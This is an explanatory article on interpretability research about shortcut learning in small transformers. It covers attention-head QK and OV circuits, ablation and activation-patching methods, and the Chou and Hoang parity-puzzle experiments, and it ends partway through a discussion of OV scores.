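# How attention-head circuits change when transformers move from shortcut rules to intended rules during training

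## What does it mean for a transformer to move from a shortcut rule to the intended rule?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or a list of numbers, and produces a prediction. Most large language models are transformers. A transformer learns its rule for making predictions during training, which starts from random numerical weights and adjusts them step by step until the outputs match the answers in a set of examples. The learned rule fits those examples but may not be the one the designers intended.

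Some transformers first learn a shortcut, an easy rule that works on most or all of the training data but fails elsewhere, and later in training come to follow the rule their designers intended. Interpretability researchers have started to trace this change to particular attention heads. Most of their evidence comes from very small transformers trained on artificial puzzles, where the experimenter can write down the main candidate rules in advance and build inputs that tell them apart.

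### Rules that agree on the training data

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) uses a puzzle of this kind. The input is a list of five integers between 0 and 19, and the correct label is the parity of their sum (odd or even). A simpler rule is to give the parity of the largest number. For the list 3, 17, 6, 4, 11, the sum is 41 and the largest number is 17, so both rules give "odd". For 3, 18, 7, 4, 11, the sum is 43 and the largest number is 18, so the correct label is "odd" but the simpler rule gives "even".

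A model that answers "odd" to the first list might be following either rule. Only lists like the second one can show which rule it follows. The training data also covers too few lists to determine the rule, since Chou and Hoang's training set contains only 16,384 of the 20<sup>5</sup> (3.2 million) possible lists, about half a percent. Any function that gives the right answers on those lists fits the data perfectly, whatever it does on the rest.

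Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that performs well on the training examples and on new examples from the same source (in-distribution inputs) but fails when the inputs change in some systematic way (out-of-distribution inputs). The intended rule works on both. Their toy network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons by location, because the training stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. Classifying by shape or by the number of white pixels would have worked just as well on those pictures. The three rules give different answers only on out-of-distribution pictures.

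The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts in terms of features instead. The designers decide which features of the input are relevant to the task, and a correlation between any other feature and the label counts as spurious. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. This definition doesn't depend on the strength of the correlation, so it suits the parity puzzle, where the experimenters can set how often the shortcut agrees with the label. They call the fraction of training examples on which the two agree the spurious ratio, *r*. Examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer are shortcut-consistent, and the others are anti-shortcut.

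To find out which rule a trained model follows, Chou and Hoang test it on an adversarial split of 2,048 anti-shortcut lists, in which the parity of the largest number always gives the wrong label. A model that has learned only the shortcut therefore scores near 0%, whereas random guessing between the two possible labels would score about 50%.

| Rule | Shortcut-consistent examples | Training set with *r* = 0.9 | Adversarial split |
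|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of the sum | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity of the largest number | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret, because an adversarial accuracy of 50% could come from guessing or from a model that follows the sum on half the lists and the largest number on the other half. A model may also follow a rule that nobody planned for. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using training data that fitted two rules equally well. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. On test strings with equal counts but bad nesting, such as ")(", most models behaved according to one rule or the other. A small group instead accepted any of these strings that began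 with an opening bracket. They cannot have been using that rule on ordinary inputs, because it gets half the invalid training strings wrong and the models were almost perfect on those. So a model can follow one rule on familiar inputs and another on unfamiliar ones, and it is sometimes a simplification to say that it has learned a single rule.

The bracket and parity tasks differ in whether the training data contradicts the shortcut, which affects any explanation of why a model would change its rule. No training string in the bracket task contradicts the counting rule, so a model that counts has no errors to correct. In the parity task with *r* = 0.9, one training example in ten contradicts the shortcut. A model that relies on the largest number keeps making mistakes on those examples, and training keeps adjusting its weights in response.

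### What an attention head computes

A transformer first divides its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and single integers in the parity task. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 64 of them in Chou and Hoang's models) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so the vector at each position is a running total of the original token's vector and everything the layers so far have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers, since later layers can use what earlier layers added.

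A layer usually has two parts. Attention moves information from one position to another, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into scores for the possible answers.

The attention part consists of several heads that run side by side, each adding its own output to the residual stream. Write $x_j$ for the residual-stream vector at position $j$. A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and its output at position $i$ is

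$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\right).$$

$W_Q x_i$ is the query of the reading position $i$, and $W_K x_j$ is the key of a position $j$ it might read from. Their dot product is a score. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, giving positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. Working code also divides the scores by a constant first, which doesn't affect the argument. The head then takes a weighted average over positions and writes it into the residual stream at position $i$.

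The formula has two parts. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only inside the attention weights, always as the product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$. This product is the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines *where* the head reads. The other two matrices appear only as $W_O W_V$, the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines *what* the head writes after reading a position. Elhage and colleagues justify the split by imagining running the model once to record all its attention weights, then again with those weights frozen. In a transformer without MLPs, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, so all the complicated behaviour comes from the choice of where to read. The two circuits are separate within a single head but interact across layers, because the QK circuit of a second-layer head reads a residual stream that already contains what first-layer heads have written.

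If the QK circuit gives each integer in the list 3, 18, 7, 4, 11 a score equal to its value, the softmax puts 99.9% of the weight on 18. If the OV circuit writes a mark for odd or even, the head then outputs "even", which is the shortcut's answer and is wrong. If the QK circuit instead gives all five integers the same score, each gets a weight of one fifth. With an OV circuit that writes 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one, the head then outputs 3/5, since three of the five numbers are odd.

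A later stage of the model still has to turn that fraction into an answer. A sum is odd exactly when it contains an odd number of odd terms, so this stage has to map 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 and 1 to even, odd, even, odd, even and odd, which no single cut-off can do. The shortcut needs only one lookup, whereas the intended rule needs the head to gather all five numbers and a later stage to combine them. Hand-built transformers for parity have the same two stages. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), a first-layer head finds the number of ones in a string of bits, and two second-layer heads test whether that number is odd or even. The four-layer construction in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) also begins with a weighted sum over all the bits. These constructions prove that a transformer can compute parity this way, but they are not evidence that training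 finds the same weights.

In this sketch, the OV circuit is the same under both rules, and only the QK circuit has to change. Trained heads could well differ. A shortcut head might copy the whole number rather than just its parity, and the MLP might then compute the parity, in which case both circuits would have to change. To tell these possibilities apart in a real model, researchers need to measure both circuits and use interventions such as ablation (switching a head off) and activation patching (replacing a head's output with its output on another input).

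The induction head, another recurring circuit, continues a pattern that has already occurred in the input. If token A was followed by B earlier and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes the circuit as a pair of heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer copies into each position some information about the token before it, so the position holding B also records that A came before it. At the second A, the induction head in the later layer matches its query against that information, attends to B and copies it. A one-layer transformer normally cannot do this, because the match requires information that a head in an earlier layer has written. Induction works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training, so several experiments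 use it as the intended rule.

### Three comparisons that go by the name of "shift"

Papers use words like "shift" and "transition" for quite different comparisons, and evidence about one comparison can be of little use for understanding the others.

The most literal meaning is a change of rule within a single training run. Researchers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and test each one on inputs where the rules disagree. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, did this with transformers that turn statements into questions. The intended rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The shortcut rule moves the first auxiliary, which produces a garbled question beginning with "Doesn't". The two rules agree on every question in the training data.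 Qin and colleagues tested each run every 2,000 steps for 300,000 steps. Accuracy was high and steady on sentences like those in training. On sentences where the rules disagree, accuracy settled at 100% or 0% in some runs and swung back and forth in others, so a change of rule within a run need not be a single step in one direction.

A second body of work compares finished models. Li and colleagues trained 270 bracket classifiers that differed in depth, number of heads, regularisation and random seed. All of them reached at least 99% in-distribution accuracy, but they learned different rules. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) narrows the cause to initial weights, the only difference between its two-layer transformers, which learned to sort lists of numbers from the same data in the same order. When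 the researchers removed the second attention layer from the trained models, some still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others dropped to almost zero. The models in these studies may have diverged from the start, without any of them switching algorithms during training.

Averaging over runs makes it easy to confuse the two cases. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that handled the longer sums and one that mostly failed. Average accuracy rose fairly smoothly with model size, largely because more runs landed in the successful cluster. Similarly, an average adversarial accuracy of 50% on the parity task may mean that half the runs are at 100% and half are at 0%.

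*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares what a transformer learns from different datasets. In its copying task, a trigger token appears twice and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time. Within each training sequence, the same number of filler tokens precedes each trigger, so the model can work out the answer's position from the sequence length. It can solve the task with that positional shortcut or with an induction head. The paper proves that the model learns the induction head if filler lengths vary enough across sequences, and the shortcut if they don't. The shift in the title is a difference between models trained on different data. No model in the proof starts with the shortcut and then gives it up, because the analysis allows each weight matrix only one step of training.

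A transformer moves from one rule to another in the ordinary sense only when the change happens within a single training run. Comparisons between runs and between datasets provide indirect evidence about this change by showing which rules an architecture can learn and what makes training more likely to produce one of them.

### Who decides which rule is intended

The word "intended" describes what the designers want, and nothing in the weights corresponds to it. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. A model that looks at the background is taking a shortcut if the task is to classify the birds by appearance, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the plumage is spurious.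 The same is true of the parity puzzle. If Chou and Hoang had wanted the parity of the largest number, the head that singles out that number would be the intended circuit, with exactly the same weights, and a model that added up all five numbers would be the one that fails the adversarial split.

Shortcuts are usually simple, but the more elaborate circuit is not always the better one. In experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues, models trained to sort lists could handle lists longer than any in training if they used both attention layers, but not if they used only one. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the models that used only one layer were the ones that could handle longer lists.

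## How do ablation and activation patching show what an attention head does?

An attention pattern doesn't show whether the model uses what a head reads. A head might put all its attention on the largest number in a list even though later layers don't use its output. To find out what a head contributes, researchers interfere with it and measure how the model's answers change. They usually do this on a finished model or a saved checkpoint, with the weights fixed, so the result describes the model at one moment and doesn't show how training produced it.

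### What to put in place of a head's output

Ablating a head means replacing its output with another value. Suppose a head in the parity model outputs 6 when the largest integer in the list is odd and 4 when it is even. Later layers use the difference between 4 and 6 to produce the shortcut's answer, but they may also work properly only when the value they receive is close to 5.

| Ablation | What the later layers receive | What it removes |
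|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The parity signal and the constant 5 |
| Mean | 5, the average over many lists | The parity signal |
| Resample | 4 or 6, taken from a run on another list | The link between the signal and the current list |
| Uniform attention | Whatever the head writes when it weights all positions equally | The head's choice of where to read |

Zero ablation is the simplest choice but the hardest to justify because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, nothing makes zero a neutral value for a head's output. If accuracy drops after a zero ablation, the cause could be the missing parity signal or the missing constant. Mean and resample ablation avoid this problem because they remove only what varies from input to input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count this as an advantage because it lets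 researchers isolate a narrow task from everything that all the inputs share. But mean ablation can set the output to a value the head never produces, such as the 5 in the example. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that resampling is preferable because both zeros and means push the model too far from activations that real inputs produce.

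Unlike the other ablations, uniform-attention ablation disables the QK circuit and leaves the OV circuit running. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) applies it to a model that learns to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. At a checkpoint from before the model's sudden improvement, the error on missing entries was 0.2236 with both the model's own attention patterns and uniform ones, so the patterns were contributing nothing yet. Transplanting the attention weights from after the improvement into the early model hardly changed the error (0.2246), which shows that those weights were no use until the rest of the network could work with them.

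On the parity puzzle, replacing a head's attention with uniform attention would be a poor way to ablate it. The intended rule can use a head that weights all five numbers equally, so this ablation would leave such a head unchanged and would make a shortcut head resemble it.

Ablation results also depend on where in the code the ablation takes place. A layer passes the outputs of its heads through the matrix $W_O$ and adds up the results, so every part of the sum mixes contributions from all the heads. Code that zeroes a slice of that sum therefore removes a little of every head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its effects on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads, using a task that required repeating a sequence of four words. Across heads, the effects of the faulty ablation had almost no correlation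 with those of a correct one (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

Even a correct ablation has side effects, because later heads' attention patterns depend on the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues therefore run the model twice. They record every attention pattern in the first run, then set the chosen head's output to zero in the second while forcing all heads to use the recorded patterns. Later heads read from the same positions as before, and any change in the answer comes through what they copy. This pattern-preserving ablation would badly understate the effect of a previous-token head, which mainly influences where an induction head attends.

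### Removing one head, or keeping only one

If accuracy falls when researchers switch off a head, that is evidence that the head was necessary, at least with everything else left unchanged. To test whether a head is sufficient, they switch off the other heads and check whether the model can still do the task.

Removing one attention head and switching off all the others in its layer can give very different impressions of the same model. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on sequences of images and labels. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters with randomly chosen labels, then repeats one of the characters, and the model has to supply its label. It reaches 99.99% accuracy using induction heads in the second layer, which has eight heads. Removing the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy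 by about 1%, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. But Head 3 scored 98% with the other seven switched off, so a small drop after removing a head doesn't show that the head is unimportant.

Removing Head 3 did little damage because the weaker heads together could make up for its loss. When Singh and colleagues kept only one head at a time, accuracy was higher for heads with greater induction strength (how much more attention a head gave to the correct label than to the wrong one). They warn that knock-out experiments alone can lead researchers to dismiss heads that perform the function.

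Keeping only one head can also mislead. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, studied a similar network that learned to look up which of two images ranks higher. Removing Head 4 of the second layer badly damaged performance, although this head had little induction strength. Removing any other head had a minimal effect. When the researchers kept Head 4 and one other head, performance rose with the other head's induction strength. The induction heads could therefore replace one another but seem to have depended on Head 4, so an induction head kept alone might have looked useless.

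Researchers apply the same two tests to whole circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures sufficiency by resampling everything outside the circuit and checking how often the model still gives the right answer. To test necessity, it keeps only the parts outside the circuit, and accuracy should fall close to zero if the circuit is necessary. A set of heads can pass the necessity test even if no single head would. For example, the eight heads of Singh and colleagues would probably pass together.

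### Patching in two directions

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second input. For example, the lists 3, 18, 7, 4, 11 and 3, 19, 8, 4, 11 both have an odd sum and three odd numbers, but the largest number is even in the first list and odd in the second. A researcher runs the model on the second list and saves the output of one head. She then runs the model on the first list, replaces that head's output with the saved one, and checks whether the model's answer moves from "even" towards "odd". If it does, the head was carrying information about the largest number. A head that averages the parities of all five numbers would produce the same output on both lists, so patching it would change nothing.

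Changing the second list changes which heads patching detects. The list 4, 18, 7, 4, 11 has the same largest number as the original list but an even sum, so patching the averaging head now has an effect and patching the shortcut head does not. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching finds only the components that deal with the difference between the two inputs. It misses any component that responds to both in the same way, however important that component is.

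Patching can also go in either direction between a clean run, which shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted run, which does not. Noising tests whether a clean activation is necessary for the behaviour, by replacing it with the corrupted one in the clean run and seeing whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising tests whether a clean activation is sufficient, by putting it into the corrupted run and seeing whether the behaviour returns.

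Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why the two directions of patching can give different results. Suppose heads A and B both feed a later component. In an AND arrangement, the component gives the right answer only if both heads send their clean signal, while in an OR arrangement one clean signal is enough.

| | Noising: corrupt A in the clean run (B stays clean) | Denoising: restore A in the corrupted run (B stays corrupted) |
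|---|---|---|
| A AND B | The right answer disappears | The right answer does not return |
| A OR B | The right answer survives | The right answer returns |

In the AND arrangement, noising finds both heads and denoising finds neither. In the OR arrangement, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. A researcher who patched in only one direction could therefore miss both heads. Ablation can also miss both heads in an OR arrangement because, like noising, it removes something from a working run. The induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied are close to an OR arrangement. Some language models have backup heads that become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled head appeared to have only about 30% of its real influence.

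Activation patching is harder to interpret when one head depends on another. An induction head in the second layer, for example, depends on a previous-token head in the first. If a researcher copies the induction head's clean output into a corrupted run, the right answer may return even though the previous-token head is still corrupted, because the copied output already includes the effect of that head in the clean run. The patch can therefore show that the induction head's clean output is sufficient to restore the answer, but not that the head can do the task alone.

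### How much the result depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues tested how much these choices affect published results, mainly using a GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name that appears only once. The circuit's discoverers had replaced everything outside it with mean values at selected word positions, and reported that it retained 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Using resampled values instead of means lowered the score, as did ablating at every position. Ablating individual connections between components, which matches how the discoverers had defined the circuit, raised the median score well above 100%.

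A score above 100% means that the isolated circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it is hard to say which of these numbers measures the circuit's quality. Miller and colleagues go further and argue that the correct circuit isn't defined until someone chooses an ablation. They use a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler, so its algorithm is known. At every position, the model outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection gives an attention head information about position. Because this information is the same for every input, resampling leaves it intact and the connection seems unnecessary, but zeroing destroys it and makes the connection essential. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had scored imperfectly when tested against the zero-ablation circuit, but all three scored perfectly against the circuit that resampling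 requires.

The choice of replacement value can also affect which of two candidate circuits looks better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size found by the same search method, and reports cases where the circuit with the better standard score does worse on held-out examples. In one group of such pairs, with zero as the replacement value, choosing circuits by this score lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. Other replacement values changed both how often these errors occurred and how much they lowered performance.

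The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Performance on a set of school maths problems fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with means. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a language model sees sums whose answers are all one too high and picks up the pattern. Ablating the heads that add the extra one made the model return to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value tailored to the input. These ablations had very large effects, which are more likely to remain when the method changes than a drop of 1 or 2%. As a sensible precaution, *Causal Localization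 of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same set of heads by removal and by patching in both directions.

### Chou and Hoang's test for a robust head

Chou and Hoang test at each checkpoint whether a head serves the shortcut or the intended rule. They combine zero ablation with activation patching and count a head as robust if it meets four conditions. Zeroing the head must reduce accuracy both on shortcut-consistent lists and on the adversarial split. Patching the head's activations from shortcut-consistent runs into adversarial runs must give a positive transfer score, and so must patching in the other direction. When dating the first appearance of a robust head in a training run, they also require the average of the two patching scores to exceed 0.5, which excludes heads that transfer only weakly.

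The reasoning is that a head serving the intended rule should help whether or not the shortcut is right, and its output should mean the same thing in both cases. The invented numbers below show how the test would classify two heads at the same checkpoint, when the model scores 98% on shortcut-consistent lists and 60% on the adversarial split. Chou and Hoang don't give a formula for the patching scores, so in this example, 1 means full transfer and 0 means none.

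| | Shortcut head | Robust head |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-consistent accuracy without the head | 80% (the head adds 18 points) | 85% (the head adds 13 points) |
| Adversarial accuracy without the head | 75% (the head costs 15 points) | 40% (the head adds 20 points) |
| Patching score, shortcut-consistent to adversarial | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Patching score, adversarial to shortcut-consistent | −0.2 | 0.5 |
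| Average patching score | −0.05 | 0.6 |
| Result | Not robust | Robust, and strong enough to count as a first appearance |

If the second head had patching scores of 0.4 and 0.2, it would still be robust, but its average of 0.3 would be too low to mark a first appearance.

The ablation half of the test is weak at both ends of the accuracy scale. A model that follows the shortcut perfectly scores 0% on the adversarial split. No ablation can lower that score, so no head can pass, even one that has begun to compute the sum but does not yet change any answers. At any accuracy below 50%, general damage to the model also tends to look like the removal of a shortcut. For example, if adversarial accuracy is 10% and an ablation damages the model so badly that it can only guess, accuracy rises to about 50%, and the head appears to have been doing harm.

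In Chou and Hoang's one-layer, one-head models trapped on the shortcut, zeroing attention raised adversarial accuracy by 42 points on average. They plausibly take this as a sign that attention was carrying out a harmful shortcut. But these models start near 0%, so we would also expect accuracy to rise by about this much if they had lost access to the numbers and started guessing. The result can't show whether the head did anything besides carry out the shortcut.

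At 100% accuracy, the bias is in the opposite direction. No ablation can raise the score, so any head whose removal changes even one answer on each split passes the ablation half of the test. That includes a head that only supplies a constant that later layers depend on. Chou and Hoang report that 96–100% of heads in their two-layer models were robust when the models reached perfect adversarial accuracy. At that accuracy, a head can fail the adversarial ablation condition only if removing it changes no answers on that split. The "robust" label therefore depends partly on accuracy by definition, so the two are not independent measurements. A model can still develop a robust head without solving the task. At *r* = 0.9, nine of 30 runs with one layer and two heads developed a robust head, but only one of the 30 solved the task.

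Redundancy can also hide a head's contribution. If two heads both supply the sum and either is enough, zeroing one alone changes no answers. Each head's measured contribution is then zero, so both fail the test. A model could therefore follow the intended rule without having any robust heads. Singh and colleagues found nearly this situation in their induction heads, and Chou and Hoang's test has no condition that switches off the other heads.

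A finer measure than accuracy would reduce some of these problems. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. If a trapped model's logit difference on an adversarial list drops from −6 to −7 when a head is removed, the head had been raising the right answer's score relative to the wrong one's, even though accuracy is 0% in both cases. Huang shows that log-probability has the same advantage. GPT-2 small got 0% of simple additions and 99.5% of word-copying examples right, so its accuracy could not fall on addition and could barely rise on copying, but the log-probability of the right answer could move either way on both tasks.

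*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) tracks 16 heads through a sudden transition by measuring how much the training loss rises when each head is zeroed. Before the transition, the increase was less than 0.02 for every head. Midway through, it was 1.41 for one first-layer head and 1.0 to 1.3 for the others in that layer. Afterwards, it was 3.1 to 3.7 for every first-layer head. Part of that growth may only reflect that the loss has more room to rise when it starts low.

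Using a finer measure, such as logit difference, doesn't correct for damage that pushes the model towards guessing. Heimersheim and Nanda note that any patch that damages the model indiscriminately can improve the logit difference if the model was confidently wrong, and a shortcut model is confidently wrong on nearly every example in the adversarial split. To distinguish a head's real influence from general damage, researchers need to compare it with other heads.

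Huang ran such a comparison on the copying task. Removing each of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. The evidence that the five heads were specific to copying was much weaker. They mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, but this difference was only weakly distinguishable from that of random heads (*p* = 0.078), and a larger repeat weakened the evidence further (*p* = 0.274). Chou and Hoang's test has no comparison of this kind, and its ablation threshold is zero, so a change in one of the 2,048 adversarial lists is enough to exceed it.

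### Tracking a variable instead of a score

Another approach is to look for a quantity that the rule needs, whatever the model's current accuracy. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a transformer to give the remainder when $a^2 + b$ is divided by 113. The model memorised its training examples early, but its accuracy on new examples rose slowly for 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and was nearly perfect by epoch 17,500. To apply the general rule, it would presumably need to compute $a^2$ as an intermediate step.

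The usual way to look for such a variable is to train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the model's activations. Linear probes found $a^2$ with perfect accuracy almost from the start, but they also found $b^2$, which the task never uses. The model represents each integer as a separate symbol, and the probes were doing the squaring themselves by identifying the symbol and looking up its square.

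Amnesic probing is supposed to correct for this by erasing all the information about a variable that a linear probe could read, then checking whether the model's performance suffers. It failed here. Erasing $a^2$ sent test accuracy to nearly zero throughout training, and erasing $b^2$ also lowered it throughout, so the method identified both variables as causes from the beginning. Because $a^2$ can be read directly from the identity of $a$, erasing $a^2$ also erased $a$, which any model needs to do the addition.

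Circuit probing gives the probe much less freedom. Lepori and colleagues freeze the model and search one attention or MLP block for a small subset of weights whose output forms clusters, one for each value of the variable. They then take one random example from each cluster and classify new outputs by the nearest example. If the frozen weights don't already compute squares, a subset of them is unlikely to produce similar outputs for two different integers with the same square.

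On $a^2$, circuit probing's accuracy rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, when test accuracy had not yet risen sharply. On $b^2$, it was 54.9% at the end of training. Chance is 50%, since only two integers share each square and one of them is used as the example. Circuit probing could thus detect the circuit for the general rule while test accuracy was still poor, which is when the ablation half of Chou and Hoang's test has trouble.

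The method also ablates the subset of weights it finds, but the result isn't enough on its own. In the failed search for $b^2$, removing the subset also destroyed the model's performance, and only the poor clustering showed that those weights had never computed $b^2$. Even when the clustering is good, the ablation is easy to interpret only if the weights do nothing else, which Lepori and colleagues consider unlikely to be completely true. A researcher also has to guess the variable in advance. For the parity puzzle, the obvious candidates would be the parity of the largest number and the count of odd numbers, but a model may use a quantity that nobody has thought to look for. Lepori and colleagues caution that in real-world systems their method can provide evidence that a computation is present, but not that it is absent.

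## What changes inside the attention heads when a model gives up a shortcut?

Some transformers trained on Chou and Hoang's parity puzzle base their answers on the largest number for hundreds or thousands of epochs, then switch to the sum. Chou and Hoang scored the heads' QK and OV circuits during training, so their measurements can help show which circuit changes when a model switches rules.

### Which models switch

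Chou and Hoang trained transformers with one or two layers and one or two heads per layer. They trained each model on 16,384 lists for 15,000 epochs, at a spurious ratio of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and ran each combination with 30 different random seeds. A run counts as generalizing if its adversarial accuracy reaches 100% at any logged epoch.

Under this criterion, a run counts as generalizing if it reaches 100% accuracy on the adversarial lists, even if it collapses afterwards. One run with one layer and two heads doesn't count because it reached only 99.95%, getting one of the 2,048 lists wrong, before it collapsed to 3%.

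| Model | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 of 30 (33%) | 2 of 30 (7%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |
| One layer, two heads | 3 of 30 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Two layers, one head per layer | 3 of 30 (10%) | 8 of 30 (27%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| Two layers, two heads per layer | 0 of 30 (0%) | 13 of 30 (43%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |

Raising the share of shortcut-consistent examples helped the two-layer models and hurt the smallest ones, whose successes fell from ten to none. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times, and the gain in the two-layer models was larger, so neither effect is likely to be luck. The benefit of a second head per layer is much less certain, since chance would produce a gap like the one between 16 and 23 successes about one time in ten.

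Chou and Hoang repeated the experiment with stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. The largest models again succeeded more often at higher ratios (1, 17 and 21 successful runs), although most of those 21 runs later regressed. The one-layer, one-head models never generalized at any ratio, so the drop from 33% to 0% appears only with weaker weight decay.

The failures of Chou and Hoang's one-layer, one-head models at *r* = 0.9 must come from what training finds, not from what the architecture can represent. The models failed 30 times out of 30 at that setting, but ten models with the same architecture got the whole adversarial split right at *r* = 0.5. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* proves that no one-layer transformer can compute the parity of a string of bits at every length. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the average number of bits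 whose flip changes the answer is the length of the string, *n*. In a one-layer transformer, that average grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$ multiplied by a power of $\log n$. This theorem is about growing lengths, so it rules out nothing for lists of five numbers.

An easier version of the puzzle uses integers from 0 to 10, which allows only 161,051 lists instead of 3.2 million. Models with two layers and two heads per layer generalized in all ten runs at every ratio, so imbalance could no longer help them. The one-layer, one-head models generalized in five, eight and one of ten runs as the ratio rose, so they still did badly at *r* = 0.9.

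The accuracy curves at *r* = 0.9 have two phases. By the first logged epoch, accuracy is nearly perfect on shortcut-consistent lists and close to zero on adversarial ones, as we would expect from models that follow the shortcut. The one-layer, one-head models stay in this phase throughout training, and none ever scores above 3% on the adversarial split. In the two-layer runs that generalize, a second phase begins a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs into training. Adversarial accuracy climbs to 100%, abruptly in some runs and gradually in others, while accuracy on shortcut-consistent lists stays high apart from brief dips.

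Each of these runs changes its rule during training. By contrast, the runs that succeed at *r* = 0.5 have no useful shortcut to learn and then give up, because at that ratio the parity of the largest number carries no information about the label.

### Scoring where a head reads and what it writes

Chou and Hoang's QK score measures how closely a head's query-key products follow the size of the numbers. It is a Spearman rank correlation, which compares two orderings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). For the list 3, 18, 7, 4, 11, a head scores 1 if its query-key products put the numbers in the order 3, 4, 7, 11, 18. If they put 7 below 4 but order the rest correctly, the score drops to 0.9.

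The QK score measures order, so a head can score 1 without attending only to the largest number. For example, if each query-key product is one hundredth of the number's value, the order is perfect, but the softmax puts only 22% of the weight on 18, barely more than an equal share. The amount of attention on the largest number has to be measured separately.

For the OV score, Chou and Hoang train a probe on shortcut-consistent lists to find a direction that represents parity, then project a head's OV matrix onto that direction. They then compute the rank correlation between each integer's projected value and its true parity.

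Even an OV circuit that separates odd from even perfectly can't score 1. Rank the 20 projected values from 1 to 20. Parity has only two values, and items that tie share the average of the ranks they take up, so all ten even numbers get a rank of 5.5 and all ten odd numbers get 15.5. A Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. Both lists here have a mean of 10.5. The squared deviations from that mean add up to 665 for the ranks 1 to 20, and to 20 × 5² = 500 for the tied ranks. If every odd number ranks above every even one, the products of the paired deviations also add up to 500, which gives the highest possible score:

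$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{500}{\sqrt{665 \times 500}} = \sqrt{\frac{500}{665}} \approx 0.867.$$

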